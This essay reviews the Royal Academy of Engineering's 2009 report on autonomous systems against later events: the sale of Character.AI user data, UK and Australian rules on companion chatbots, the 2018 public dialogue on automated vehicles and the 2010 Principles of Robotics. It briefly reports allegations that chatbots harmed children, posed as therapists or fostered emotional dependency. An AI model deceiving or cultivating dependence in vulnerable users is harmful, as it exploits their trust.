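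That exclusion may protect fewer people than it seems to. A woman of 19 who confided in a character at 16 now has an adult's account, and under the announced terms, the buyer appears to get her old conversations. The buyer might also get the conversations of a boy who gave a false date of birth when he signed up. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the British government's response to a consultation on children's online safety, includes a finding by Internet Matters that 13 per cent of 9-to-16-year-olds had used a false birth date to get round an age check.

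Of the Academy's worries, the case most clearly supports the one about data. A bankruptcy court had to decide what happens to these intimate records, and it was not among the Academy's three candidates for making that decision. Consent was also a problem, for adults as well as children. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said Character.AI had promised not to sell users' data, so even a careful adult would not have expected this sale.

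The worry about tricks matches these cases less closely. If the allegations in the lawsuits are true, children could have been harmed without mistaking a character for a person. A chatbot that plays a therapist is a trick of a sort, but it fakes a qualification rather than a human identity. As for isolation, neither the lawsuits nor the sale shows whether companion chatbots make their users lonelier.

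The Academy did not foresee many of the people who would use artificial companions. It concentrated on older people, even though it also listed robot babysitters. It also seems to have expected a family or doctor to introduce a companion for a particular purpose. A teenager can start confiding in a chatbot alone, and it may be a general-purpose one she first used for homework. If nobody designed the chatbot as a companion, probably nobody asked the Academy's questions about it.

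### British rules on companion chatbots

The main British law on companion chatbots is the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces. It requires services to deal with illegal content and to protect children from harmful material, such as encouragement of suicide. But it covers only search services and services where users share content with one another (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). Character.AI is probably covered, because its users publish characters. Two ministers acknowledged in the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the Act does not cover a chatbot that draws answers only from its own model and has no sharing function. So a lonely person may have less protection with a private companion than with one on a public platform.

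The Crime and Policing Act has since given ministers a power to close this gap. It became law on 29 April 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Companies could face penalties of up to 10 per cent of global revenue, but the new measures cover only illegal conduct, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. It would probably be legal for a companion to encourage a widow to talk to it all day and stop seeing her neighbours. MPs had also rejected proposals to criminalise developers of harmful chatbots, according to Figueiredo's *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026).

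The government's plans for companionship itself cover only children, and in July 2026 they had yet to be put into regulations. Under-18s would lose access to chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, and other chatbots could not offer them sexual role-play. Chatbots, except those typically used in business or customer service, would also have to impose regular breaks on under-18s. The government had not decided how long or how frequent the breaks should be.

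Critics cited by the law firm CMS say that a ban aimed at sexual or romantic chatbots may miss general companion apps that foster emotional dependency. A bill passed by Australia's lower house addresses dependency more directly. According to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*, services would have to shield children from chatbots that are built to seem emotionally close to their users and to make them rely on the chatbot instead of on other people. The bill's concern is close to the Academy's worry about tricks, and its protections would apply even if the child knew she was talking to a machine.

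The British plans do nothing for the older people the Academy had in mind. An 80-year-old with dementia would get no compulsory breaks. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can act against a chatbot that endangers public health if it is presented as a treatment for a mental health condition, as a modern Beat the Blues presumably would be, but probably not if it is presented only as a friend.

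## What role did the report give the public, and where does it stand in early UK AI governance?

The advice to ask older people what they wanted from a smart home was part of a broader argument about the public's role. The Royal Academy of Engineering called for public debate throughout the 2009 report, but it was wary of basing many decisions on the results.

### What consultation was for

The Academy wanted government to consult the public before anyone invested in road infrastructure. Once a motorway has sensors and a control centre, the public can only use them or let the money go to waste. Because road charging was likely to be introduced at the same time, the Academy thought early discussion would help to "build a model that will be considered acceptable". It did not claim to know how drivers would respond. They might welcome the convenience, since passengers already give up control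 on trains and planes. They might also mind less if they handed control to their own car rather than to a central operator.

In the report's conclusions, the Academy saw two ways for engineers to use public opinion. If an area of research worries people, engineers can scrutinise it more closely, or "public attitudes can be addressed through communication". The Academy added that public opinion should not be the only thing directing research funding, and that nobody should apply the precautionary principle "too liberally".

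That choice leaves out changing the machine. If people fear that a smart home will film them in the bath, telling them it has no camera is the right response when that's true. If it does have a camera, more communication won't help, and the designers should remove it. The report's introduction said that developers should take public concerns into account, but its conclusions left this out. The Academy also didn't say who decides whether a worry is mistaken or justified. By default, engineers would be judging objections to their own work.

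The Academy's remark about precaution is confused. The precautionary principle usually means acting against a possible serious harm before the evidence is conclusive. The Academy described it as a moratorium on research wherever there is "evidence of concern", but people may worry about a machine that is harmless or fail to worry about one that is dangerous. It's easy to argue against halting research because of worry alone, but harder when there is real but incomplete evidence of danger, which engineers would often have about a machine that keeps learning after its release.

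### Railways, heart transplants and mobile phones

The Academy supported its position with the examples of three technologies that succeeded despite objections. Many people opposed the railways, which caused deaths. Heart transplants met resistance when they were new. People complain about mobile phones but use them anyway.

All three are success stories, so they can't show how often the objectors were right. Two of them also fit the argument badly, because neither involved simply pressing on and explaining things better. After a few heart transplants in the late 1960s, most of which ended in early death, British surgeons largely stopped until 1979, yet the operation still became routine. Objections to the danger of railways led to safer trains. After about 80 people died in a collision near Armagh in 1889, Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains.

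The Academy observed that people accept risks they choose, or feel they control, more readily than risks that others impose on them. A transplant patient consents to the operation. A phone owner chooses the phone but not the mast beside the school, and masts attracted fierce local campaigns from people who presumably owned phones. Like the mast's neighbours, a pedestrian who shares a street with a driverless lorry hasn't chosen to do so, nor has the owner of an older car chosen to have a route closed to it. By the Academy's own reasoning, the popularity of phones is weak evidence of how they will react.

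Smart homes are somewhere in between, because an occupant may choose one freely or accept one because her daughter insists. The Academy also warned that people who accept autonomous machines on the battlefield won't necessarily accept them in daily life, which is another reason to be careful with analogies.

### Too early or too late?

The press took up the report quickly. McCarthy listed eight outlets that had covered it, including the BBC, Reuters, New Scientist and The Economist. Some of the coverage strayed from the debate the Academy had in mind. The Register asked how to scold a robot chauffeur that runs over one's granny. The Independent spent several paragraphs on an American battlefield robot that had nothing to do with the report. The robot was designed to fuel itself on organic matter, and its maker had been forced to deny that it would eat human flesh.

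Sumit Paul-Choudhury asked in New Scientist whether the debate was needed or would only delay useful technologies, according to Experientia's blog post on the coverage, *Are we ready for the Autonomous Age?* Speaking at the launch, Will Stewart had given one reason for having the debate. Stewart expected a "yuk factor" when an autonomous surgeon made a mistake, because people would find the mistake inhuman in a way that a human surgeon's is not. The bioethics reply *Keeping the On/Off Switch* complained instead that the opening questions came late.

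If driverless vehicles were safer than human drivers, each year of delay would mean avoidable deaths. But public discussion doesn't seem to have held them up in Britain. The government's main public dialogue on them took three months, while the legal framework is still incomplete in late 2026. The criticism that the report came too late is fair for the smart homes already on sale, but 2009 was early enough to consult people about driverless roads before anyone had bought much.

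### The 2018 dialogue

That dialogue ran from October to December 2018. The Department for Transport commissioned it with Sciencewise, a public programme that helps citizens and policymakers discuss new technologies. McCool (2019) reported the results in *CAV public acceptability dialogue* ("CAV" stands for connected and automated vehicle). A total of 158 people in Abergavenny, Glasgow, Leeds, Millbrook and Milton Keynes completed at least two of three workshops, which lasted an evening, a full day and a half-day.

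Participants questioned specialists and officials. Each participant also picked five criteria from a list of 33, such as affordability or feeling in control, and used them to compare three imagined futures with the present. In three of the places, some participants tried a simulator, a self-driving pod or a highly automated car. An oversight group checked the materials for balance. Its members included Ford, Age UK, the road safety charity Brake and an adviser on disabled people's transport, so it represented car makers, older people and road users, who had been missing from the Academy's roundtable.

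Most participants were positive about what the vehicles might do but doubted that the benefits would arrive. They wanted to know whether the vehicles would be safe, whether everyone could use them, who would be in control, and how Britain would move from today's roads to automated ones. McCool found that answering participants' questions did not remove their worries, because they used the answers to ask harder questions. This counts against treating communication as a way to settle public concern, but it supports holding more than one workshop.

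Participants also disagreed about overrides, a question the Academy had left open. Some found it reassuring that a passenger could take back control. Others pointed out that the passenger might be drunk, have no licence or be absorbed in a book. "I'd rather be driving!" said one participant in Leeds about having to stay alert in a self-driving car.

Sharing vehicles was unpopular. Many participants would share a journey only if it cost at least 25 to 50 per cent less than their present one, and some would not share whatever the saving. Participants expected automated vehicles to become common in 20 to 30 years. Riding in a pod at ten miles an hour persuaded some that it would take longer than they had thought. The Academy, by contrast, had told readers that robotic vehicles were closer than they might think.

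The researchers had expected younger people to be keener and older people to be warier, a possibility the Academy had also raised about smart homes. McCool found no clear pattern by age. Many older participants were excited about getting around more easily, and younger participants were often more alert to data security. The sample was too small to prove that age makes no difference, and people who spend two days discussing transport may not be typical.

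### Did the dialogue change anything?

Sciencewise expects bodies that commission a dialogue to be willing and able to change their minds. The independent evaluator, 3KQ, looked for signs of this in its final evaluation report on the Department for Transport's *CAV Public Acceptability Dialogue* (2019). The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government unit in charge of the policy, had used the results in a draft strategy, but 3KQ thought they were unlikely to change the strategy's goals substantively. They mainly affected the strategy's wording and how the unit explained its work. The unit also used the findings to support making safety and security central to its budget plans.

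Part of the reason may be that the department's social research team, rather than the unit, ran the project. 3KQ reported that too few policymakers had helped to choose the questions. The organisers had also given less priority to a planned question about government's role, to make time for vehicle sharing, though they recorded views on government's role when participants raised it. Parliament had also passed the 2018 insurance Act in July, three months before the first workshop.

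Participants tended to regard automation as inevitable. They still thought they should influence how it happened, but 3KQ concluded that they saw it as perhaps being done "to" them and not "with" them. This is the Academy's distinction between imposed and chosen risk, and a few workshops couldn't make the risk feel chosen if the main decision seemed to have been made already.

The evaluation came out in August 2019, too soon to detect slow effects. The 2024 Act covers safety and who is responsible for a crash, as participants wanted. But lawyers and engineers had been asking for the same things for years, so the Act is poor evidence that the dialogue worked. From what 3KQ could see, the government used the public's views mostly to improve its communication, one of the two uses the Academy had proposed.

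### The roboticists' principles of 2010

The best case for the report's influence concerns a set of principles that experts drafted in September 2010, at a New Forest retreat run by two research councils, the public bodies that fund British research. *Robot ethics at the EPSRC societal issues panel* (Winfield, 2009) describes a discussion of robots and autonomous systems by the engineering council's panel in November 2009. Alan Winfield, a Bristol roboticist, introduced the discussion with Noel Sharkey, who had contributed to the Academy's report three months earlier. In *Can robots be Three Laws safe?*, Winfield (2010) called the retreat an outcome of that discussion. Blay Whitby, who had given a presentation at the Academy's roundtable, became one of the principles' fourteen authors.

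Some of the same people were involved in both the report and the principles, so some of those at the retreat must have known about the report, but the evidence shows no further connection. Neither of Winfield's posts mentions the report, and *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the principles published six years after the retreat, does not cite it. Sharkey and Whitby had done their own work on robot ethics and did not need the Academy to introduce them to the subject.

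The content overlaps a good deal, but the principles are more definite. Boden and colleagues say that:

- robots should not be designed solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security
- humans are the responsible agents, and robots should comply with existing law, including on privacy
- robots are products, and should be safe and secure
- robots should not deceive vulnerable users in order to exploit them
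- it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot

The Academy had asked which human in the chain should answer for an injury. The 2010 group suggested a register, like the one for cars, that would give an injured person a name to start with. Fault could still be shared, for example between a designer and a user who had modified the robot. The register would not close the responsibility gap that Matthias described. Edwards, a technology lawyer at the retreat, raised this problem in *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists* (2010), asking whether a manufacturer could be negligent if it could not reasonably foresee what its robots would do after months in use.

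In its commentary on deception, the group warns that once a user is attached to a robot toy, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs that cost the owner money. The proposed remedy is to let users find out what the robot really is.

The public's role was mostly to be reassured. Edwards wanted to avoid the "moral panics and backlashes" that had met genetically modified (GM) crops and the MMR vaccine, and told a reader that the rules were meant "above all, to reassure the public". In its accompanying messages, the group cautioned roboticists against ending up like GM scientists, whom nobody believed any more. The Academy had claimed that public concern does not usually halt a technology, but had not mentioned GM crops, the obvious counterexample.

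Others were consulting the public more directly. UWE's *Robotic visions* describes conferences at which young people and roboticists developed a shared vision for robotics that informed a policy document. The project also held a seminar in Parliament in March 2010.

The principles' later influence is easier to trace than the report's. By 2016 a British Standard on the ethical design of robots had incorporated them. RCUK's *Robotics and autonomous systems*, the research councils' timeline of the field up to 2013, includes the retreat and even a medal the Academy gave for public engagement with robots, but not the Academy's report. The omission is weak evidence that the report had little influence, because the timeline was meant to highlight work the councils paid for.

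### The official reviews

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology published a briefing, *Autonomous Road Vehicles*, in 2013, four years after the Academy's report. Ministers then announced a review of the law in that year's Autumn Statement, according to the UK Government's call for evidence, *Review of the legislative and regulatory framework for testing driverless cars*. The review led to the Department for Transport's *The Pathway to Driverless Cars* (2015).

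The Department for Transport's review has chapters on product liability, insurance and data protection, all of which the Academy had raised. Its main finding was that the law was no barrier to testing automated vehicles on public roads, and the department claimed that the UK had one of the most welcoming regulatory environments in the world. This finding is compatible with the Academy's earlier complaint that the lack of a legal framework was holding up development, because a company can test a car under existing law long before it can sell one that nobody has to supervise.

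The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) responded to a different problem. The committee had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, and the government couldn't produce one. The committee called for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to identify principles, advise ministers and foster public dialogue. The Academy had also called for public discussion, but without saying who should organise it.

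It is unclear whether the 2009 report helped to shape the details of the car review or the committee's inquiry, each of which had its own trigger. The report came first and covered the same topics, but that isn't evidence of influence, because anyone considering driverless cars would soon think of insurance and blame. The committee's inquiry has a clearer link to the 2010 principles, since the committee quotes Margaret Boden, who co-wrote them, on the limits of AI.

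The Academy's 2015 event summary, *Innovation in autonomous systems*, lists the report first under further reading, though an institution citing itself is weak evidence of influence on anyone else. By then the Academy's focus had shifted to growth and markets. One speaker wanted Britain to use regulation "for competitive advantage", and another thought better communication could tackle the problem of public acceptance.

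### What recurs, and what is absent

The Academy came back to safety and ethics in 2020, through the National Engineering Policy Centre. This time the Royal Academy of Engineering and its partners looked for problems common to different sectors, and wanted engineers to work on them with other disciplines. One of the old questions returned almost unchanged. In 2009 the Academy had asked when an autonomous system is good enough, and a 2020 article of its own was titled *How safe is safe enough?*

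The Academy's concern about responsibility also recurs in the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, which made accountability one of five general principles for regulators to apply.

The 2009 report's largest omission is general-purpose AI. Nearly every machine it discusses has a particular job, such as driving a lorry or monitoring a flat, and can be judged on whether it does that job well enough. A model that writes software, answers medical questions and keeps a teenager company has no single job to test. The report does not anticipate a body like Britain's AI Security Institute, which now examines the most capable models. It also does not discuss bias, which the Commons committee treated as a separate problem in 2016.

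The report does not name a regulator either. The Academy asked who would certify autonomous systems but did not answer. The 2024 Act answers the question for road vehicles, but the white paper left AI in general to existing regulators, each within its own field, so there is still no single answer. The Academy also set no deadlines, saying only that regulation should be in place "in good time", which is too vague to show whether a government has missed it.
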